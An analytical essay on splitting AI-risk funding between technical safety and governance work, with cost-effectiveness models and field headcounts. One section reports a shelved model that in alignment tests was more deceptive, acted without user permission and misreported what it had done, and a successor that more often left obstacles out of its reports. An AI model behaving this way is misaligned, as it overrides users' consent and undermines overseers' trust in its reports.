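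The even split assigns credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to spending. A funder in Case A who can afford to solve only one problem should choose the cheaper one and expect little from solving the other. A funder in Case B who can afford to solve only one problem would gain 2 points from doing so, and should look for partners to pay for solving the other. Under the proportional rule, both funders would divide their money equally.

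Another approach counts the overlap separately. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights for different classes of causal mechanism that add up to exactly 100%. If mechanisms that require both technical and coordination failure form their own class, the simplest breakdown of Case A gives that class 25 of the 40 points, or 62.5%. Mechanisms that require only technical failure get 12.5%, as do those that require only coordination failure, and the remaining 12.5% is risk that neither solution removes. This describes the case better than a 50/50 split does, but the rule cannot turn it into a budget because the largest share belongs to both technical safety and governance.

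### The alignment tax

Developers may know how to make a system safer but find that the method is expensive, causes delays or weakens performance. Alignment researchers call these drawbacks the "alignment tax". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described two broad ways to deal with the tax, reducing it and getting developers to accept it. Technical research mainly does the first and governance work mainly does the second.

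In a simple version of this idea, the only drawback of making an advanced system safe is delay. The work takes a number of months that nobody knows in advance, and developers will wait only so long. If it takes longer than that, they release the system anyway and catastrophe follows.

Suppose the time needed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 12 months, and developers will accept 3 months. The catastrophe happens if safety takes more than 3 months, so the risk is 9/12, or 75%. In general, if *M* is the longest time that safety might take and *D* is the delay that developers accept, then as long as *D* is no greater than *M*,

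risk = 1 − *D* / *M*

Technical researchers could cut the time needed by a quarter, to between 0 and 9 months, which would make the risk 6/9, or 66.7%. Governance workers could instead persuade developers to accept one more month, which would make the risk 8/12, also 66.7%. If both succeeded, the risk would be 5/9, or 55.6%. Either success alone would lower the risk by 8.3 percentage points, but both together would lower it by 19.4, which is 2.8 more than the sum of the separate reductions.

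In this model, every failure has both a technical cause and a coordination cause. If safety takes seven months and developers accept a delay of only three, they are four months short. Researchers could close that gap by making the method faster, or governance workers could close it by securing more time. The risk would fall to zero if safety took no time or if developers accepted a 12-month delay, so technical failure and coordination failure each account for 100% of it.

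Here each kind of work makes the other more valuable, but that changes if developers are already patient. Suppose they accept nine months instead of three, so the risk is 3/12, or 25%. Cutting the time safety work needs by a quarter brings the risk to zero, since it would never need more than nine months. Persuading developers to accept three more months also brings the risk to zero, so once either kind of work has succeeded, the other has nothing to add. People who agree completely about how the danger works could therefore still disagree about whether the two kinds of work support or replace each other, because they have different views of how patient developers are.

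The interaction matters less when the changes are small. If researchers cut the time needed by 1% and governance workers lengthened the accepted delay by 1%, the combined gain would be almost exactly the sum of the separate gains. A funder considering one modest grant can therefore estimate its effect separately, although that effect still depends on what the other side has achieved so far. For example, extending the accepted delay from three months to four removes 8.3 percentage points of risk when safety work may take up to 12 months, and 11.1 points when it may take up to nine.

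The model is much simpler than the world. Developers differ in how long they will wait, and one impatient developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers may also not know how long it would take to make a system safe, or may wrongly believe they have already done so. If no method of making the system safe exists, delay won't help, and the only protection left is not to build it.

### What respondents wrote about how the causes interact

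Several of Bensinger's respondents described interactions like these in their comments. One gave 25% for the shortfall question and 30% for the misalignment question. Under the proportional rule, the 5-point gap would give governance work about 17% of the effort. But this respondent thought that a civilisation able to pause everything for such a huge research project must be very willing to give up competitiveness, and could therefore remove the vast majority of the risk. The 25% counted as technical therefore includes the benefit of waiting. Another respondent, who gave 20% for both questions, had a similar difficulty, because a world that put so much effort into technical safety would probably also put far more into governance and ethics.

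The respondent who gave 10% and 5%, and so had a negative remainder, found it quite plausible that coordination failures could do enormous damage and that a truly massive research effort could fix them through technical work alone. The respondent's examples included nuclear war and resistance to authoritarianism. If that is right, some of the risk that a funder would assign to governance also belongs to technical research.

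Another respondent answered 26% and 66%, and gave three reasons for the 40-point gap. Somebody might solve alignment, but the developer who mattered might apply the solution badly or not at all. Alignment might always reduce capability, so that competition led to disaster. Or alignment might be impossible. The first is mostly a coordination failure, the second is the alignment tax, and the third is a technical failure that no research can fix. The proportional rule would still assign all 40 points to governance work, giving it about 61% of the effort.

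Another respondent gave 20% and 90%, a much larger gap of 70 points. This person thought technical safety research was necessary but not sufficient, and that avoiding catastrophe would take a major effort on a much broader range of things. Under the rule, technical research would receive only 22% of the effort. But if it is necessary, cutting it back could make the rest of the effort useless, much as in Case B.

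One respondent with a simpler view, who gave 10% and 12%, explained that even if researchers solved the technical problems, the people building AGI might not follow the research. A reader who subtracts one answer from the other has roughly this risk in mind, and for this respondent the difference was only 2 points.

The respondent who gave 25% and 30% seems to have had something like Case A in mind, since either a huge research effort or a willingness to wait would remove most of the danger. The one who gave 20% and 90% was closer to Case B. Averaging their numbers gives a share that describes neither view and hides a disagreement that matters more to a funder than the share does.

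Dafoe expected both patterns. In the Future of Humanity Institute essay, he wrote that work on safety and work on competition are sometimes substitutes, because progress on one lowers the burden on the other. At other times they are complements, because a better understanding of the risks from competition could help researchers choose what to work on, and technical ways of verifying what an AI developer is doing could make international agreements easier to reach. He concluded that people should work on all the promising strands and that those in different fields should keep talking to each other. This is sensible, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to give to each.

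### OpenAI's decision to hold back a model

Even a fairly well-documented event can be hard to assign to one cause, as a recent decision by OpenAI shows. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and at times did not accurately disclose what it had or had not done.

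This case shows that holding back a flawed model requires both tests that reveal how it behaves and a company willing to miss a planned launch. Without the tests, even a patient OpenAI might have released the model without knowing how it behaved, and the tests would have changed nothing if the company had been unwilling to delay. If the decision prevented any harm, all of that harm was preventable by technical work and also by the company's restraint. The case is not evidence about the size of the risk, since nobody has suggested that releasing this model would have ended humanity.

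The tests and the restraint complemented each other, but a quick repair would have made restraint unnecessary. If OpenAI had known how to correct the model's behaviour in a few days, it could have kept to its October date. Jain described the decision in similar terms, saying that for anything regarding safety and alignment, "there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

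OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the report that it had shelved the earlier one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the company as competing fiercely with Anthropic, which was days away from its stock market debut. The 50 days can't all be attributed to repairs and counted as the alignment tax on this model, because OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents.

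It is also unclear how far the company fixed the original problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the new release. On most alignment evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That comparison does not include the shelved GPT-6.1, so the new model may still be a large improvement on it.

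Suppose this remaining flaw later caused serious damage. An investigator could accurately call it either a technical failure, because OpenAI had not managed to remove the flaw, or a coordination failure, because the company knew about it and released the model during a commercial race. Two survey respondents who understood the event in the same way could easily attribute it to different causes.

### When a split is good enough to use

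A rough split between technical and coordination failure can still be informative if one of them clearly dominates. Doctors, for example, can usefully say that smoking matters more than some rare exposure, even though both interact with other causes.

In Case C, the risk is again 40% with neither problem solved and 5% with both solved. Solving only the technical problem lowers it to 8%, while solving only the coordination problem lowers it to 36%. The technical solution removes 32 points if it comes first and 31 if it comes second, and the coordination solution removes 4 or 3. Solving both removes 35 points, and the technical share of that is between 89% and 91%, whichever solution comes first. Somebody who reports "about 90% technical" therefore gives a funder accurate and useful information about the risk.

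The same calculation gives a much wider range for the other cases. In Case A, the technical share is 86% if the technical solution comes first and 14% if it comes second. In Case B, the shares are 6% and 94%, respectively. The Shapley value is the midpoint, 50%, in both cases, so it leaves out the range that a funder needs to see.

A split can also be informative where harm would follow even from perfectly aligned systems, which do exactly what their owners want. In the Future of Humanity Institute essay, Dafoe called one such danger "value erosion". Competition can push people to sacrifice safety for performance, and it can also push them to sacrifice other things they value, such as privacy or equality. He thought this could eventually lock in bad values permanently. He also described "structural" risks, which are hard to blame on any one person or group. He compared them to the combustion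 engine's contribution to urban sprawl and climate change, which nobody intended.

Alignment research would do little to prevent harm from aligned systems, so the share of risk that comes from misaligned systems limits how much it can help. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% from perfectly aligned systems and 5% from misaligned ones, counting each catastrophe only once. Alignment research can then remove at most a fifth of the total risk, however the two causes interact within the 5 points. Bensinger's survey cannot reveal such a view, because his misalignment question leaves out harm from systems that do what their deployers intended. A researcher who was very worried about value erosion could have given low answers to both questions, and would then appear to think there was hardly any coordination risk.

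The ceiling holds only if technical work has no effect on that part of the danger. The respondent who gave 10% and 5% would dispute this. Developing ways to verify an agreement is also technical work, although funders often count it as governance. Anyone who uses the ceiling should first decide which budget pays for verification projects.

A funder can use a split if the decision stays the same whichever problem is assumed to be solved first. The funder can check this with four estimates of the risk: with neither problem solved, with only the technical one solved, with only the coordination one solved, and with both solved. If the technical share ranges from 70% to 80% depending on the order, the funder can conclude that most of the risk is technical, but not whether the share is above 75%. If it ranges from 14% to 86%, the funder should drop the split and ask how the two kinds of work affect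 each other.

Bensinger's survey provides at most two of the four estimates. Taken at face value, the mean answers put the risk from misalignment at 40% now and 10% after an enormous research effort. The survey provides no estimate of the risk if developers and states did everything safety required but research continued as before. If that risk were 10%, as in Case A, coordination failure would account for 30 points, the same as technical failure, and the proportional rule would give technical research half of the effort. If it were 35%, coordination failure would account for 5 points and technical research would get 86% of the effort. The 75% that readers get by subtraction lies between these figures, and the survey provides no reason to prefer it to either.

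## Turn a share of risk into the value of extra effort

A funder with another $1 million to give wants to know how much risk the money would remove. Even if the two causes were perfectly separable, a share of risk would describe only the size of each danger, not how much another grant would reduce it. Effective altruists often estimate this by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt (2016), a researcher at Oxford University, presented a precise version of this formula in a talk. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, uses nearly the same one in its guide *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

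### The formula

Each factor is a ratio:

- Importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in effort
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in effort / extra unit of effort

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in effort. This leaves the good done per extra unit of effort, which is the marginal value.

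Suppose technical failure carries 10 percentage points of risk, so removing 1% of it is worth 0.1 points. Suppose also that a 1% increase in effort would remove 0.1% of that risk, and that 200 people already work on it, so one more person is a 0.5% increase. The marginal value of that person is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 points of risk

With 2,000 people already in the field and everything else the same, it would be a tenth of that.

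Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the formula is mathematically trivial, since he had only added terms that cancel. He defended it by arguing that the separate factors are easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

A risk survey supplies at most the first factor, and the 80,000 Hours scoring system suggests that this factor settles little by itself. The system scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference, and considers a gap of up to three points more of a close call. A 75% to 25% split is a threefold difference, or about one point. By this standard, respondents would have to attribute about 99% of the risk to one side for the split alone to decide the ranking.

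### When the proportional rule is right

The same factors show when effort should follow the shares of risk. Suppose a cause carries risk *r*, has tractability *k* and receives effort *x*. Suppose too that returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of effort removes the same amount of risk. Leaving out a constant, the risk removed is

*r* × *k* × ln(*x*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *k* is 0.1, each doubling removes about 7% of the risk. The value of one more unit is the slope of this curve:

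marginal value = *r* × *k* / *x*

Here *r* stands for importance, *k* for tractability and 1/*x* for neglectedness.

Now imagine somebody who controls all the effort on two causes. As long as one more person would achieve more on one cause than on the other, this planner can reduce the risk further by moving people across. The planner should stop when the marginal values are equal:

*r*₁*k*₁ / *x*₁ = *r*₂*k*₂ / *x*₂

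Rearranging this gives *x*₁ / *x*₂ = *r*₁*k*₁ / (*r*₂*k*₂), so the best division of effort is in proportion to *r* × *k*. If both causes are equally tractable, *k* cancels and the best division is in proportion to the shares of risk. This proportional rule also requires the causes to be separable and returns to be logarithmic.

Equal tractability is a strong assumption. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies less than people often suppose. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if effort doubles. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, for the same 10% chance. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline. Most problems worth considering should fall between these extremes, but that range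 is still a hundredfold, compared with a threefold difference in a 75/25 split.

The rule is easier to justify for someone who knows nothing about how hard either problem is. Cotton-Barratt conjectured that people who know the benefits of solving several problems, but not how hard they are, should work on all of them in parallel, with effort proportional to the benefits. He did not prove this, and a funder who has talked to people in both fields knows something about how hard the problems are.

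Even when its conditions hold, the rule describes how to divide the world's total effort, including what others have already committed. Cotton-Barratt calls this absolute priority and distinguishes it from marginal priority, or where extra resources help most. He recommends marginal priority for individuals and small groups, and a single funder or researcher is nearly always in that position.

### Two examples with invented numbers

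In both examples below, the total risk is 20 percentage points, 1,000 people work on it and the causes are separable.

| | Crowded technical field | Stubborn coordination problem |
|---|---|---|
| Technical risk | 14 points | 6 points |
| Coordination risk | 6 points | 14 points |
| Tractability of technical research | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Tractability of governance work | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| People in technical research | 900 | 500 |
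| People in governance work | 100 | 500 |
| Value of one more technical researcher | 0.0016 points | 0.0018 points |
| Value of one more governance worker | 0.0060 points | 0.0014 points |
| Technical share under the proportional rule | 70% | 30% |
| Best technical share of all effort | 70% | 56% |

In the example where the technical field is crowded, 70% of the risk is technical, but the next person does almost four times as much good in governance. This is because 900 of the 1,000 people already work in technical research, while the proportional rule correctly assigns only 700 to it. If nobody changes fields, the next 286 people should all go into governance.

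A funder who applied the rule only to new money would remove much less risk here than they could. Suppose the funder can pay for 100 more people. Putting 70 into technical research and 30 into governance would remove about 0.26 points of risk, while putting all 100 into governance would remove about 0.42.

In the stubborn coordination problem, 70% of the risk comes from coordination failure, but the next person should still go into technical research. Both fields are the same size, so neglectedness makes no difference. Governance work addresses more than twice as much risk, but technical research is three times as tractable, so an extra person reduces risk more there. The proportional rule gives the wrong answer for the total here as well, because the two kinds of work are not equally tractable.

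### Where logarithmic returns come from

People who don't know how hard a problem is have good reason to expect logarithmic returns. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute in 2014, Cotton-Barratt modelled a problem that remains completely unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold, at which point it is completely solved. Nobody knows the threshold, even to the nearest power of ten. He proposed treating every doubling of effort within the plausible range as equally likely to reach it. If the range runs from *a* to *b*, the chance of success by the time effort reaches *x* is

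ln(*x* / *a*) / ln(*b* / *a*)

Suppose alignment could take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years. That range contains about ten doublings, so each adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. When the total is 1,000 researcher-years, one more adds about 0.014 points. At 10,000, it adds a tenth as much. These are estimates made before the work starts. If people have already spent 1,000 researcher-years without success, they can rule out the easiest possibilities, and the next researcher-year adds about 0.022 points.

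In this model, tractability depends on how uncertain people are. It equals 1 / ln(*b* / *a*), which is about 0.14 for a thousandfold range and 0.07 for a millionfold one. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* makes the general point that the wider the uncertainty, the less likely a given amount of extra effort is to be decisive. Two funders could therefore agree on the risk and the existing effort but disagree by a factor of two about the value of another researcher, only because one is less sure how hard alignment is.

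A whole field can also have roughly logarithmic returns if it contains many problems. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the problems' difficulties span several powers of ten and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. If people start with the easiest problems, they will find about as many at each power of ten as at the one before, but solving them will take about ten times as much effort. He expected this pattern to break down near the beginning and end of a field.

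Some evidence supports it. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while resources for science grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has followed a similar pattern, although he notes that this may have other causes too. But *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring how research output responds to effort, warns that poor data and other problems can make the estimates highly uncertain or unreliable.

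Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields, but closer to a square root in new ones. If returns follow a square root, each doubling of effort reduces the marginal value by about 29%, rather than the 50% expected with logarithmic returns.

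This difference matters a lot to the proportional rule. With square-root returns and equal tractability, a 70/30 split of risk calls for about 84% of all effort on the larger risk. Open Philanthropy tended to assume logarithmic returns for grantmaking, but according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* it used a flatter curve for the global health charity evaluator GiveWell. On that curve, each doubling of spending reduces the marginal value by only about 23%, and the larger risk should get about 91% of all effort. In the example of the crowded technical field, using the GiveWell curve for both fields reverses the advice, because the next person would be worth about 2% more in technical research. Nobody knows which curve fits either field, so a funder should run the calculation with more than one.

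### Where they fail

Many problems have a threshold, but returns to effort on them can still be logarithmic. A campaign to pass a law gets nothing for coming close, but Cotton-Barratt thought his model might cover political lobbying because campaigners often don't know how much effort a law will take. If they know only that it will cost between $1 million and $100 million, raising the total budget from $3 million to $6 million adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of success.

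The model fails when people know roughly where the threshold is. If a campaign has $3 million and certainly needs $5 million, another $1 million achieves nothing unless somebody else provides the rest. A commenter on the post about the tractability range gave the example of COVID vaccines. Going from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced and distributed a vaccine for billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance of doing so. In such cases, the funder needs to know what others will give and whether the total will be enough.

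The first people in a field may also achieve less than those who follow. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, looked at problems that almost nobody worked on, such as the welfare of baitfish, and came to see their neglect as partly a disadvantage because new causes have set-up costs. In governance, the first grant in a country might pay for an office and introductions to officials, and only the second for any policy work. The formula would greatly overstate the first person's value there, because *x* is close to zero. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales, but is unsure and expects this more within organisations than across whole problem areas.

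Deadlines cause a different difficulty, because *x* measures how much work people do but not when they finish. Cotton-Barratt notes that in ordinary research somebody will probably solve a solvable problem eventually, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. If a dangerous system is coming, extra work prevents the catastrophe only if it moves the solution from after the system's release to before it. Suppose a training programme will produce its first useful research in five years, and a funder sees a 50% chance that such a system will arrive before then. The funder should count at most half the value the programme would have without a deadline. A draft law that is ready in six months would lose much less of its value.

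Finally, in the logarithmic formula more effort always reduces risk, but some work can increase it. A lobbying campaign might provoke opposition to all regulation, for example, and a safety technique might help developers build more powerful systems sooner. A commenter on the same post reported that Luke Muehlhauser thought almost all the AI governance interventions he looked into were as likely to be net negative as net positive. Their expected value could still be positive if the possible benefits are larger than the possible harms, but a funder can't infer a benefit from the size of the risk. Mistakes are also more serious in a small field. If tractability is negative, dividing it by a small *x* gives a large harm, and a clumsy campaign may well do more damage if it is the field's first than if it is the hundredth.

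### Criticisms of the framework

A common complaint is that people count neglectedness twice. Suppose governance has 100 people and technical research has 900, so a funder multiplies the value of governance work by nine. If the funder also rates governance as more tractable because nobody has done the easy projects yet, the shortage of people has raised the estimate twice. 80,000 Hours addressed this in 2017 by redefining tractability, which it calls solvability, as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. The funder should therefore judge tractability by comparing the effect of doubling governance from 100 people with that of doubling technical research from 900, and count the smaller starting number only under neglectedness.

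According to *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017), the exact definitions make the product of the three factors equal expected value, but the factors are then no longer rules of thumb and probably don't match how people use them. Someone who can estimate all three might as well estimate the effect of a grant directly. 80,000 Hours replies that direct estimates are extremely hard for political advocacy and original research, which are most of what a funder of AI safety pays for. The framework is most useful when the funder knows something about each factor but has no direct estimate of the result.

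Another complaint is that people treat neglectedness as good in itself, when 80,000 Hours warns that it is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. The mathematician Richard Hamming said his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or teleportation because they had no way to attack those problems. If few people work on AI governance because most early funders had a background in computer science, the shortage is a reason to enter the field. If experienced policy staff avoid it because governments won't listen, the shortage suggests that the problem is hard to make progress on. Cotton-Barratt prefers the word "uncrowdedness" because people sometimes take "neglected" to mean that a problem deserves more resources.

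Multiplying average risk by average tractability can mislead even someone who uses every definition correctly. Suppose a researcher thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or very hard. If it is easy, the risk is 2 points and tractability is 0.2. If it is very hard, the risk is 38 points and tractability is 0.002. The averages are 20 points and 0.101, and their product is about 2.0. The correct method, multiplying within each possibility and then averaging, gives about 0.24. The product of the averages is more than eight times too high because most of the risk is in the case where research helps least. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes this problem and recommends directly estimating the chance that extra effort makes the difference. A mean from a risk survey is one of these averages, and the funder can't tell from it whether the respondents who see the most risk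 also expect research to achieve the least.

The formula also treats each cause separately, although technical and governance work affect each other's value. Howes (2021), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, describes a model by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg in which the risk of extinction is a product of probabilities, such as the chance that a disaster begins and the chance that it then spreads. For AI, the risk might be a 50% chance that somebody builds a dangerous system times a 40% chance that they release it, or 20%. Cutting either probability by a tenth lowers the risk to 18%, so each kind of work acts on the whole 20% risk. If each 1% increase in effort lowers the relevant probability by a fixed percentage, the best division of effort depends only on tractability, not on each cause's share of the risk.

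A funder making one small grant can still use the formula in such a case, if *r* is the risk that each kind of work could remove given progress in the other kind so far. Large funders and coordinated groups change those figures as they spend. 80,000 Hours recommends that groups use a portfolio approach, in which they estimate the best overall allocation and then decide which way to move from the current one.

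## Count the effort already made on each side

An extra person adds more where fewer people already work, so a funder needs to know how much effort each side receives before using any estimate of each side's share of the risk. Neither field has an official register, and funders mostly rely on estimates individuals have compiled from public information.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed recent estimate, with about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work, which includes governance research, policy and advocacy, as of September 2025. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount shared among several people. For 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

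He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what he called an "intuitive guess" at the FTEs in each. Readers corrected some entries. One noticed that Apart Research appeared twice on the technical list, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and he replaced both with one entry of 30. The corrected technical list has 604 FTEs at active organisations. His table of non-technical organisations adds up to 489, slightly less than the 500 in his summary. The calculations below use 604 and 489.

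The ratio of technical to governance people probably fell less than the headline figures suggest, which is from 3 to 1 in 2022 to 1.2 to 1 in 2025. McAleese also estimated annual growth of 21% for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical ones. Working backwards from 2025 at those rates gives about 340 technical and 220 non-technical FTEs in 2022, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Governance grew faster after 2023, so 220 may be too high, but some of the apparent fivefold increase in governance probably comes from organisations he had missed the first time. A commenter noticed that McAleese's estimate of technical people in 2016 had similarly risen, from fewer than 50 to more than 100.

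No similar count for 2026 appears to exist. One estimate put the number of people expected to finish technical research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, compared with several hundred for governance fellowships. The technical side may therefore be outgrowing the governance side again, although many fellows will not find a job in the field.

### Where to put evaluators, regulators and ethics institutes

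Three evaluation teams account for 100 of the 604 technical FTEs: 50 at the UK AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. They do technical work, but companies and governments use their results to decide which systems need restrictions. A funder who counts technical support for rules as governance could reasonably move all three teams to the governance list. Governance would then be the larger group, with 589 FTEs to 504 in technical research.

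Some organisations do both kinds of work. McAleese counted another 25 FTEs at the UK institute as non-technical, and split Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, into 5 technical and 20 non-technical FTEs.

The largest non-technical entry is the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs. It helps enforce the European Union's AI Act, and much of that work has little to do with existential catastrophe. Leaving the office out reduces the governance total by a tenth.

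It is also unclear how many staff at broad ethics and policy institutes should be counted. The count includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A commenter who worked there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them dealt with the governance of transformative AI, and that some of those mainly did technical evaluation. The commenter expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Counting only a quarter of the staff at the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute removes about 41 FTEs. Also leaving out the European AI Office reduces the governance total to about 400.

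### The people missing from the count

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the count measures only how many people work at AI safety organisations. Many academics study safety without using that label or belonging to such an organisation. The list gives his own centre 10 technical FTEs, but he thought it had about 18. He also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list names only one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University.

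Another commenter extrapolated from the earlier revisions and suggested that the current technical figure might be 50 to 100% too low, which would put the true number between about 900 and 1,200. Nobody seems to have made the same calculation for governance, but a third commenter mentioned a very large social science literature on AI policy, so the governance list may have similar gaps.

Company staff are the largest known omission. McAleese counted 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, or 85 in total. He looked for teams that worked on safety or interpretability full-time and acknowledged that the companies might have many more people who did so occasionally. One commenter put DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40.

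In March 2026, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a much higher, though rough, estimate of safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She used it to argue that the companies spend very little on safety compared with making their systems more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, more than 13 times the figure on the 2025 list.

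Replacing the 85 with her 373 would raise the technical total from 604 to 892. But Mentat notes that the column's figure isn't based on a clear definition of safety work. Some of the 373 may work on everyday harms, such as a chatbot's effects on its users' mental health, and do little about existential catastrophe.

### Philanthropic money

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder's technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a wider total that also covers security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). That total rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and the funder expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

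Neither document gives a separate figure for governance. Subtracting the technical grants from the wider total leaves $194 million for 2025, but this is not the governance budget. It also includes money for security and training, and it may exclude some governance grants.

The largest grants are easier to classify. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than Coefficient Giving gave to technical safety in all of 2025. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

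By comparison, grants under Coefficient Giving's call for governance proposals typically range from $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years. Matching the Resolution grant would take 40 two-year grants at the top of that range. Some governance grants outside the call are larger. Epoch AI, for example, is to receive $68 million over three years, and most of its staff are on the non-technical list.

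These commitments do not measure current effort, because the recipients will spend the money over several years and first have to hire people. A funder who expects that hiring to succeed should still count some of the future hires now, because someone who finishes a training programme in 2028 will enter the field that the 2026 grants have paid for.

Other philanthropic funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million. Both amounts cover technical and governance work. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, planned to give away $1 billion in 2026, but its causes include medical research and the economic effects of AI, so most of that sum counts as neither technical safety nor governance.

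Governments also pay for both kinds of work. The UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation together employ 135 of the 1,093 FTEs that McAleese counted. Of these, 50 are technical and 85 are not.

### What companies will pay for

Companies' spending on safety could be as large as the philanthropic total. Coefficient Giving complains that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company. If each of the 373 people in Olson's count cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, the companies would spend $373 million, a little more than the $351 million above.

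Many people argue that philanthropists should concentrate on governance. Companies have commercial reasons to make their systems do what customers want, but little reason to fund campaigns for binding rules that could delay or forbid their products. If companies will fund alignment research anyway, a donor's dollar adds more to governance work.

The same premise can support the opposite conclusion. In a discussion with Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, one reader argued that companies would use a solution to alignment if it did not cost them too much. The reader thought this a more plausible bet than out-lobbying an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars. Green-Lowe agreed that companies would adopt most good technical ideas soon after someone invented them. Outside technical research is more useful if companies are willing to adopt safety methods.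 Outside money is less necessary if they are also willing to pay for the research, but a company may well adopt safety methods without paying for the research behind them.

Critics of the argument from commercial incentives say that companies fund only the safety research that helps their products. A method that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions has obvious commercial value. Research on whether a future system might hide its goals from its developers has much less, at least until customers start to worry about it. On this view, a donor should subtract the product work from the total technical effort and may find the rest quite neglected.

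Public data can't show how much of AI companies' research is about safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 research posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. A commenter pointed out that the analysis had left out a separate website where Anthropic puts much of its safety research. Another said that leading companies rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable, although many still publish commercially useful safety research. Published work therefore tends to overstate safety's share of research on those models, and nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

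Anthropic is also an exception to the claim that companies won't pay for governance. It has given about $40 million to a political group that supports candidates who favour more government oversight of AI, though it may see a commercial advantage in rules that also bind its rivals.

### Researchers and advocates

Some kinds of governance work can be crowded while others are short of people. In 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time equivalent AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He counted policy analysts and people in similar roles as researchers, and people in government relations or communications as advocates. He counted managers who did both as half a researcher and half an advocate.

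He took his data from organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He left out government employees, technical alignment researchers, people who train or recruit others, and the ten staff of his own organisation. He also left out Epoch AI, and counting its staff as researchers would have raised the ratio. He did not publish the list of names, so other people can't easily check his classifications. McAleese's list, which is global and uses different definitions, gives a similar result. It puts 79 of the 489 non-technical FTEs, or 16%, at organisations that he classed as advocacy groups.

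Green-Lowe also sees research as support for people who try to change the law, so its value depends on how many of them there are to use it. Suppose a paper makes every advocate 1% more effective. With 56 advocates, it does about as much good as hiring half an advocate, and with 560, as much as hiring five or six. He concluded that the field should have more advocates than researchers and that many researchers should change jobs.

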